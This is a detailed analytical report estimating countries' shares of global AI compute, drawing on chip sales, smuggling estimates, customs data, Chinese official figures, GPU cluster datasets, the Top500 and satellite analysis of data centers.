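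Revenue gives a rougher check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year. That averages $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips, compared with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Huawei may sell its other chips much more cheaply or keep many of them for its own cloud, but the total could also be below 1.5 million.

These uncertainties have little effect on estimates of countries' shares of the world's compute. If the world adds about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei's output is about 3% of that, and doubling it would raise China's share of the new compute by about three percentage points.

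### Smuggling, estimated from diverted chips

Nobody reports smuggled chips, so analysts infer their number from known cases. In its April 2026 model, Epoch AI estimates the number twice, once from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains abroad and once from the black market inside China. Both estimates cover only chips that physically entered China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the 2024 and 2025 cases reported in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of this compute. In one, the US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that apparently had far fewer chips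 in its data centers than it had imported.

Epoch AI then corrects the total in two directions. Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips got there, and it reduces all the cases by roughly another 20%. It also has to add the smuggling that nobody detected:

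smuggled compute = alleged compute that reached China ÷ detection rate

The middle of the Supermicro range is 106,000 H100-equivalents, the middle of the Megaspeed range is 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. Reducing the sum by 20% leaves about 153,000. If investigators detected 25% of smuggled compute, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be 610,000. It would be 190,000 if they detected 80% and 1.5 million if they detected 10%. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone produces nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate.

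Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects smugglers to be easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But little direct evidence supports any particular rate. If investigators are more likely to notice large operations than small ones, they may have detected much more than 25% of the smuggled compute, and the true amount smuggled would be nearer the bottom of the interval.

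### Smuggling, estimated from resale

The resale estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The method comes from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who used it to estimate smuggling in 2024. Much of the evidence came from newspapers. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores, and one seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

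Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20. For 2024, the middle of these ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would make the total nearly 150,000. The model's median is probably higher, because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the middle of the range.

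To combine these ranges, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for chip sales. Each round draws a random number of sellers and random sales for each one, then adds up the chips. It also draws a market-wide factor that raises or lowers every seller's sales together. Without this factor, large and small sellers would mostly cancel out and the range would be too narrow, while giving every seller the same random sales figure would make it too wide. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

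### Combining the two estimates

In each round, the simulation also averages the diversion and resale results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is higher than the weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which should be below 615,000 because diversion gets more weight. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have long tails of very high values. A very high value from either distribution raises the average for that round, which moves the combined median up.

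Averaging also narrows the interval, because a low value from one estimate is often combined with a higher value from the other. The combined interval starts at 290,000, while the diversion interval starts at 180,000 and the resale interval at 230,000. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The evidence behind them overlaps somewhat, since five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists and the Financial Times's report of $1 billion in smuggled chips may include some of the Supermicro servers. The lower end of the interval is therefore less certain than it appears.

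### Why the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates differ

| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, chips | 2025, H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates of chip numbers are fairly close, given that CNAS's 90% interval runs from about 17,000 to 770,000. Different assumptions about chip models account for much of the gap in compute. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, and Epoch AI assumed about 83%. In both estimates, most of the rest were A100s, which are a third as fast. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, citing the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times's finding that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the black market. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.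 A little over half of the gap between their 2025 estimates comes from the number of chips, and the rest comes from chip speed.

ChinaTalk also counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS figure as a full H100. With the chip mix CNAS assumed, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 instead of 452,000.

The three estimates only partly confirm one another, because ChinaTalk began with the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's resale model borrows its method and some of its ranges. New cases can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case came out.

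### Evidence from trade records

Customs data provide a separate check. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion difference between China's and Malaysia's figures for servers. Such a mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade is called a mirror gap.

Smugglers have less reason to lie about their goods in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, than in Malaysia. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for another place in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October, with servers declared as electric components. If such a shipment got through, it wouldn't appear among Malaysia's server exports.

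If the whole gap consists of AI servers, it amounts to about 93,000 H100-equivalents at H100 server prices, or 138,000 at B300 server prices. That is 14% to 21% of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled compute.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices generally record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their next destination. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong would therefore count as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong but a Chinese import from Malaysia. But the gap excludes any chips that smugglers also hid from Chinese customs or sent by other routes.

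There is direct evidence for the Malaysian route. In December 2026, TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* reported Gigabyte's statement that it had shipped the server to Malaysia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that, after press coverage of Chinese imports through the region, the United States began requiring licenses in November for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

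In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched public documents for individual transactions. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments equal only 0.4% of the mirror gap with Malaysia. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the documents name. The findings are good evidence that the routes exist, but analysts can't use them to determine whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

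Nvidia has said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasts with China's active black market. Nvidia does check some buyers. According to Epoch AI, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese firm was large enough that Nvidia staff inspected the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Still, Nvidia's claim is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's indictments, or with the restricted chips that reporters have photographed inside China.

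### How smuggling changes China's share

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded their sale to someone. Correcting for smuggling therefore moves compute from other countries to China without changing the total:

China's share = (recorded Chinese compute + smuggled compute) ÷ world compute

Epoch AI estimates that China owns just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1.05 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and domestic chips add up to 1.37 million, partly because they include about 200,000 H100-equivalents from small Chinese designers. Most of those chips are also missing from the 20 million world total, so they have to be added to both China's total and the world total when calculating China's share.

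| Smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 | China's share, from Epoch AI's ownership figure | China's share, from ChinaTalk's parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 660,000 (median) | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 13.3% | 14.7% |

At the median, smuggling raises China's share by about three percentage points, to between 8.6% and 10%. The upper figure matches the one from customs records.

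The high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents looks unlikely. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the smuggled chips are among the about 3.3 million H100-equivalents without an identified owner, and sovereign projects probably hold about 1 million of those. If smugglers had taken 1.6 million, only about 700,000 would remain for all other unidentified buyers worldwide.

Subtracting the median estimate of smuggled chips also lowers the highest possible American share by ownership, from about 90% to about 87%.

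### China's official count

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes its own figure for the country's "intelligent computing" capacity. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, specifies that it uses 16-bit speeds. The official unit is the EFLOP/s, or a billion billion operations per second, so the conversion is:

H100-equivalents = official EFLOP/s × 1,000,000 ÷ 989

The ministry's figure for the end of June 2025 was 788 EFLOP/s (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*). An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this is equivalent to about 797,000 H100s.

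The official count is lower than the independent estimates. By June 2025, China had legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei had made roughly 435,000, assuming it produced half of its 2025 output by then. Together, these exceed the official count by about 100,000, without including smuggled chips or those from smaller Chinese designers.

Six months later, at the end of 2025, the figure had doubled to 1,590 EFLOP/s, or 1.61 million H100-equivalents, according to China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). That is 8% of the world total. It lies between the independent estimates without smuggling (1.05 to 1.37 million) and those that include the median estimate of smuggling (1.71 to 2.03 million).

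| End of | Official figure (EFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The newest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS, from *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report gives growth over the previous year as 146%, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025.

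The match at the end of 2025 does not prove any smuggling estimate. The official count rose by 536 EFLOP/s in the last quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 540,000 H100s. That is about as much compute as Huawei produced in the whole year, and legal imports had nearly stopped by then. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates could account for only part of the increase. More likely, officials added facilities they had previously missed, or data centers switched on chips that had arrived earlier.

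The official count may include older or slower processors that independent estimates leave out, as well as chips from China's smaller designers. It may also use inflated speeds. For some chips, Nvidia's datasheets list a second speed, twice as high, that applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. If officials used those speeds, their total would be too high when converted to H100-equivalents.

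The count could also be too low. CGTN reports that over 80% of the capacity is in eight national data center hubs, which suggests that officials mostly count large facilities. Owners of smuggled chips in smaller buildings have little reason to report them, although the published figures don't show whether officials include smuggled chips. Official figures also differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of China's National Institute of Data Development as giving 2,400 EFLOP/s for the end of June 2026, 10% more than the ministry's figure.

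The ministry's figure of 1,882 EFLOP/s is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, close to what independent analysts estimate. Some news stories have treated it as evidence of a hidden stock of Chinese compute. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares it with China's total on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. But the Top500 uses 64-bit speeds, which on AI chips are far lower than 16-bit speeds, and it omits most AI data centers because it lists only machines whose owners submit results.

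The ministry aims to reach 9,800 EFLOP/s by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is 9.9 million H100-equivalents, about half the world's total at the end of 2025.

By the official count, China's capacity grew 1.6-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for rated compute, it roughly doubled in those nine months, to about 41 million H100-equivalents. China's share by the official count would then have fallen from 8% to a little over 6%.

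## Adding up known GPU clusters

Another way to estimate national shares is to list the places where AI chips run and add up the compute in each country. Analysts can do this without guessing at prices or product codes because some owners announce how many chips they have installed. The method is limited because most owners don't publish their chip counts.

The largest public list, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers about 500 GPU clusters that started running between 2019 and early 2025. As of March 2025, clusters in the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance and clusters in China about 15%. But the researchers estimate that the list includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute. They assign each cluster to the country where it is located, so their shares can be compared with the customs estimates but not with the estimates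 of who owns the chips.

### How a cluster gets onto the list

Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it contains AI chips, is on one continuous campus, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started running. The threshold therefore rises over time. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and about 2,000 by March 2025. A country that spreads its chips over many small sites will have a lower recorded share than one with the same number of chips at a few large sites.

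The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, and for each country by name. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract any clusters and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 candidate clusters, which they checked by hand. They also used existing lists of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

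Each record has labels that let analysts filter out doubtful entries. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), "certainty" reflects how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described, and "planned" marks clusters that are not yet running. The table shows how these filters reduced the full dataset to the records used to calculate the national shares.

| Filter | Records removed | Records left |
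| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 825 |
| Too small, or outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single site | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty lower than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned | 113 | 470 |

One cluster can appear in several announcements, which can create duplicate records. For example, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s in March 2024, and its later paper on the Llama 3.1 model described training on 16,384 H100s. Those were probably some of the same chips, so the dataset marks the second record as a possible duplicate. The researchers apply this label when they think the chance of duplication is above about 25%, so they probably remove some clusters that aren't duplicates. When an owner expands a cluster, the researchers add a new record and stop counting the old one from the date the expansion starts running.

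### Filling in missing chip counts

To calculate a cluster's performance, analysts need the number and type of its chips, but owners often leave out one or both. Analysts can sometimes work out the number from other data. For example, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers lists 3,106,752 GPU cores for the German system Jupiter. Each of its GPUs has 132 of these cores, so it has 23,536 GPUs. Dividing the number of Jupiter's ordinary processor cores by 72, the number on each processor chip, gives the same result.

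Other announcements are vague. Oracle advertised a cluster that "scales up to" 65,536 of Nvidia's H200s. According to a note in Epoch AI's data, Oracle may only have been advertising its ability to build one. Epoch still labels the cluster "existing" and "likely", and it makes up about 6% of the list's total performance.

If an owner gives only a site's power capacity, analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing that capacity by an assumed power draw per chip. This method is rough, so estimates can differ for sites of the same capacity. The dataset lists 45,000 Blackwell GPUs at a planned 100-megawatt site in North Dakota and 40,000 at another in Oklahoma. For sites that will open years from now, Epoch AI also assumes that performance per watt will keep growing at its past rate of 1.26-fold a year.

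The country can be uncertain too. Epoch AI lists a country for 95% of clusters but a more specific location for only 74%. It places several large cloud clusters in the United States with no city or address. The reason recorded for one company is that most of its operations are there. If analysts often inferred the country this way, they could count some chips that American companies keep abroad as part of the US share.

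### Two different American leads

Pilz and colleagues give their national totals in two units, and the American lead over China is much larger in one than in the other.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 9.1 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 4.8 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s ÷ 16-bit speed of an H100 | 920,000 | 192,000 | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents, as published | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |

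The paper's text describes the lead as "almost 9 times", which doesn't match either ratio.

The ratios differ because of how the researchers calculate H100-equivalents. They take the highest speed they have for a cluster in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. This works for a cluster with a known 8-bit speed. If the record has only a 16-bit speed, the formula divides a 16-bit speed by an 8-bit one, and the cluster counts for half of what it should. Epoch AI lists a 16-bit speed for 442 of 482 records but an 8-bit speed for only 237.

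This mostly affects China, where announcements often give a cluster's total speed without naming the chips. One Chinese cluster from October 2024 has a recorded speed of about 3 × 10^19 16-bit FLOP/s, or about 30,000 H100s. The formula gives about 15,000. To protect its sources, Epoch AI rounds Chinese figures to one significant digit and hides cluster names, so the public table shows 10,000.

The totals show how widespread the problem is. If a fraction x of a country's performance is counted at half, its published total is its 16-bit total multiplied by (1 − x/2). For China, 110,000 ÷ 192,000 is 0.57, so x is about 85%, compared with about 15% for the United States. Some of the halving is legitimate, since a few older chips have no 8-bit mode.

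The ratio of about 5 is therefore better, and the 75% and 15% shares are based on it. Measured in the published H100-equivalents, the American share would be roughly 80% and China's roughly 10%. Even the 16-bit figures for China are uncertain, because Chinese owners often don't specify the number format.

### How much of the world's compute is on the list

To estimate coverage, Pilz and colleagues divided what was on their list by outside estimates of the total. They did this separately for chip types, for companies, for China as a whole, and for the clusters used for the largest AI training runs.

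| Compared group | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20% to 37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8% to 16% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800, made for China | Under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0% |
| All Chinese compute at the end of 2024, in 16-bit FLOP/s | 20% |
| Clusters used for the 25 largest training runs | About half |

Coverage also varies between companies. The list has 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Among Chinese companies, it has 3% of ByteDance's reported chips and 0% of Tencent's. Governments are more open than companies. Cloud companies have some incentive to advertise their biggest clusters but little reason to publish the rest.

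Epoch AI's later sales data support the overall estimate. They imply that the world had about 9 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. The clusters on the list had about 1.1 million, or 12% of that total.

### Why uneven coverage distorts the shares

If the list included exactly 12% of every country's compute, each share would be correct. If coverage differs between countries, an analyst can correct for this by dividing each country's recorded compute by its coverage:

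true compute = recorded compute ÷ coverage

Suppose the list covers 14% of the compute in every country except China, where it covers 7%. For every 100 units on the list, the United States has 75, China has 15 and all other countries have 10. The true amounts are 75 ÷ 0.14 = 536 for the United States, 15 ÷ 0.07 = 214 for China and 10 ÷ 0.14 = 71 for the others. Correcting for coverage therefore raises China's share from 15% to 26% and lowers the American share from 75% to 65%.

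| Assumption about coverage | United States | China | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal everywhere | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 7% in China, 14% elsewhere | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 20% in China, 11% elsewhere | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Coverage is probably poor in China. Chinese owners may want to avoid attention from American regulators, especially if they have smuggled chips, and the Federal Reserve's economists treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Coverage of Nvidia's chips for China also looks very poor, though this check misses the many Chinese clusters whose records list a speed but no chip type.

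Comparing the list with China's total compute avoids that problem. The market research firm IDC estimated that China had 7.25 × 10^20 16-bit FLOP/s at the end of 2024. The list included 1.46 × 10^20, or 20% of that total, compared with about 12% for the whole world. Coverage of 20% corresponds to the last row of the table, where China's true share is 9%. If IDC's total is too low, the list covers less than 20% of China's compute, and China's true share is above 9%.

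The customs estimates also suggest that the list covers some countries better than others. They put 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. To match those shares, the list would have to cover Chinese compute about 1.4 times as well as American compute, and compute in other countries about half as well as American compute. Poor coverage of other countries is plausible, since the researchers say they may miss clusters whose owners publish in languages other than English and Chinese. However, the list and the customs estimates cover different periods, so part of the gap may come from real changes in each country's share.

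Because the list has so few clusters, a single one can also change the shares. The largest, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips and slightly more 16-bit performance than all the recorded Chinese clusters combined. Without it, the American share would be 70% and China's 19%. Epoch AI warns that any country's true share could easily differ from the recorded one by five percentage points or more.

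Trends are even less reliable. China's recorded compute grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's estimate of its total grew only 1.7-fold, because the list went from covering 10% of China's compute to 20%. Pilz and colleagues also found that China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, and they are unsure whether the peak was real. Better recording of Chinese clusters probably doesn't explain the peak, because the list's coverage of China stayed between 12% and 14% from 2020 to 2022. The list may have missed more American clusters in those years.

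### The dataset since 2025

After the paper came out, Epoch AI kept updating the list and renamed it from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters", because some of the clusters do work unrelated to AI. The shares barely changed from the paper's in data as of May 2025. Among the 417 clusters with a known country, start date and 16-bit speed, the United States had a 74.5% share, China 14.1%, the European Union 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%.

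There is no comparable set of shares for 2026. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now describes the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to a newer database of data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, from only 86 sites. Epoch AI estimates each site's compute mostly from satellite images and permits, but still uses the cluster list as one way to find sites. A data center missing from the list may therefore be harder to discover, unless news reports or satellite images reveal it.

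### Counting clusters that don't exist yet

The dataset is easy to misuse because the full version includes planned clusters, some of them enormous. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the American company TRG Datacenters, credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, second to the United States with 39.7 million. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025.

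TRG Datacenters ranked countries by their total compute, using 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset. It doesn't mention removing planned clusters in its description of the method, and the totals show that it left them in. The table compares its numbers with the planned clusters in Epoch AI's data.

| Country | TRG's total (H100-equivalents) | Planned clusters in Epoch AI's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
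| United States | 39.7 million | At least 37 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | About 23 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | About 7 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million, all at one site |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | At least 1.1 million |

The power figures are also close. The six planned clusters that Epoch AI lists in the Emirates have a combined capacity of 6,360 megawatts, and TRG Datacenters reports 6,400 megawatts for the country.

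A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, accounts for about 20 million of the Emirati total, or most of it. Nobody knows which chips it will contain. Epoch AI based its figure, which it calls a very rough estimate, on the campus's power capacity and completion year, and assumed nearly six times the 16-bit performance per watt of an H100 cluster. The same power would support about 3.5 million H100s.

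Adding up the rows also counts some capacity more than once. The 5-gigawatt campus includes a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, which has its own row, and the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE have a third row. About half of the 39.7 million for the United States comes from a single rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI labels "unlikely".

TRG's ranking puts China seventh, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, just behind India. China has more clusters on the list than any other country, but nobody has announced Chinese sites on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the amount of construction that companies and governments have announced. Voronoi reported that the top ten countries "collectively operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s, which is the sum of TRG's ten totals and about four times what the world had at the end of 2025.

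Epoch AI recommends a processed version of the dataset that leaves out rumors, possible duplicates and clusters that may not be on a single site. An analyst who wants shares of existing compute still has to check that every remaining record is labeled "existing".

### The Top500 list

Before lists of AI clusters existed, analysts often compared countries' computing power using the Top500, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993. Its benchmark, LINPACK, measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the speed of AI chips has grown much faster in these formats than in 64-bit arithmetic.

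On the LINPACK benchmark, Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer is only about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. In 8-bit operations, Eagle's rated speed is almost seven times Fugaku's. National shares based on LINPACK would therefore greatly overstate Japan's AI compute compared with America's.

Most AI clusters are also missing from the Top500, which relies on owners to submit results. Running the benchmark interrupts the training or serving of AI models, and companies may not want competitors to know how much compute they have. El Capitan, a US government machine, became the fastest on the list in November 2024, but it has only 22% of the performance of Colossus.

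Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. The United States had put several Chinese supercomputing centers and chip companies on its trade blacklist, partly over military uses, and Pilz and colleagues think the owners wanted to avoid further scrutiny. A fall in China's share of the list since then could mean only that new Chinese machines are missing from it.

Researchers have kept using the Top500 list because it offers decades of consistent data. Pilz and colleagues cite three analyses of supercomputers that relied on it alone, the latest by Chang and colleagues in 2024. Benhari and colleagues also used it in 2024 to find that the top machine's 64-bit performance grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. That is a reasonable use of the list, but the growth rate doesn't apply to AI, where the 16-bit performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between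 2019 and 2025.

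## Measuring data centers from satellite images and power

Epoch AI's newer database uses satellite images to estimate how many chips a data center has, so it doesn't depend on owners announcing the number. A large AI data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment is visible in the images. Analysts use that equipment to estimate how much electricity the site can use, and from that they estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub and now calls it AI Data Centers. Like the customs estimates, it counts chips by location.

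### Finding a site

Researchers at Epoch AI learn of new sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and databases. Sometimes they start with only a county. After the New York Times wrote about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of Madison County and found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's sites, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

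A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, substations are often inside a building, so the researchers look for the cables coming out.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Epoch AI buys commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, to see the cooling equipment.

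American permits fill in some of what satellite images leave out. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Designers often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their total capacity is a clue to peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Because permits can be out of date and images show what builders have installed, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues for using images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not an outside test of Epoch AI's numbers.

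### From cooling to chips

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's cooling capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying by the number of units gives the site's cooling capacity, and from there:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

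For example, one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts under standard industry assumptions.

Sometimes analysts start from the power of the whole site, which a permit or a grid operator may state. The calculation is then:

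chips = site power ÷ overhead for cooling and losses ÷ power per chip

The overhead is the site's peak power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server's power, plus 14% for other computing equipment.

The type of chip is usually a guess. Epoch AI bases its guess on what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes a Google building from early 2026 contains TPU v6e and v7 chips, and a Microsoft building from the spring of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

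### A 500-megawatt site

The table shows how much this guess matters for a hypothetical site with 500 megawatts of total power and an overhead of 1.4.

| Step | If the chips are H100s | If the chips are B300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site power | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| IT power (÷ 1.4) | 357 MW | 357 MW |
| Power per chip, with server and other equipment | 1,450 W | 2,280 W |
| Chips | 246,000 | 157,000 |
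| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.53 |
| Compute in H100-equivalents | 246,000 | 396,000 |

The H100 figure assumes an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts and is close to the 1,472 watts per GPU that CoreWeave's disclosures imply for 2024. The B300 figure comes from a SpaceX filing, which gives 220 megawatts for 110,000 chips, or 2,000 watts each before the 14%.

With B300s, the site has 36% fewer chips but 61% more compute. An overhead of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would add 17% in either column.

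Chip generations can change a power-based estimate of compute even more at a real site. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the Omaha data center has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, which is 4.5 times the compute on 1.7 times the power.

### How close the estimates come

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true value. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data, so it will probably do worse on a new site. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for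 IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin as if it had cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for their size, so the estimate was too high.

Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good place to compare satellite estimates with company figures because SpaceX disclosed its chips and power when it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX reported about 210 megawatts for its first group of 110,000 chips there. By June 2026, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power,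 10% below the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI derives from the filing. The test wasn't blind, since Epoch AI had the company's figures when it published these comparisons.

Analysts can also use a site's power to work out what a chip count means. SpaceX calls its first chips "GB200 processors", but Nvidia's GB200 is a unit containing two GPUs. If SpaceX had meant 110,000 of those units, the site would have had 220,000 GPUs, and 210 megawatts would have given each only 955 watts. A Blackwell GPU alone can draw 1,000 watts or more, so SpaceX must have meant 110,000 GPUs.

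Satellite images are especially useful for exposing inflated claims. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt when a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

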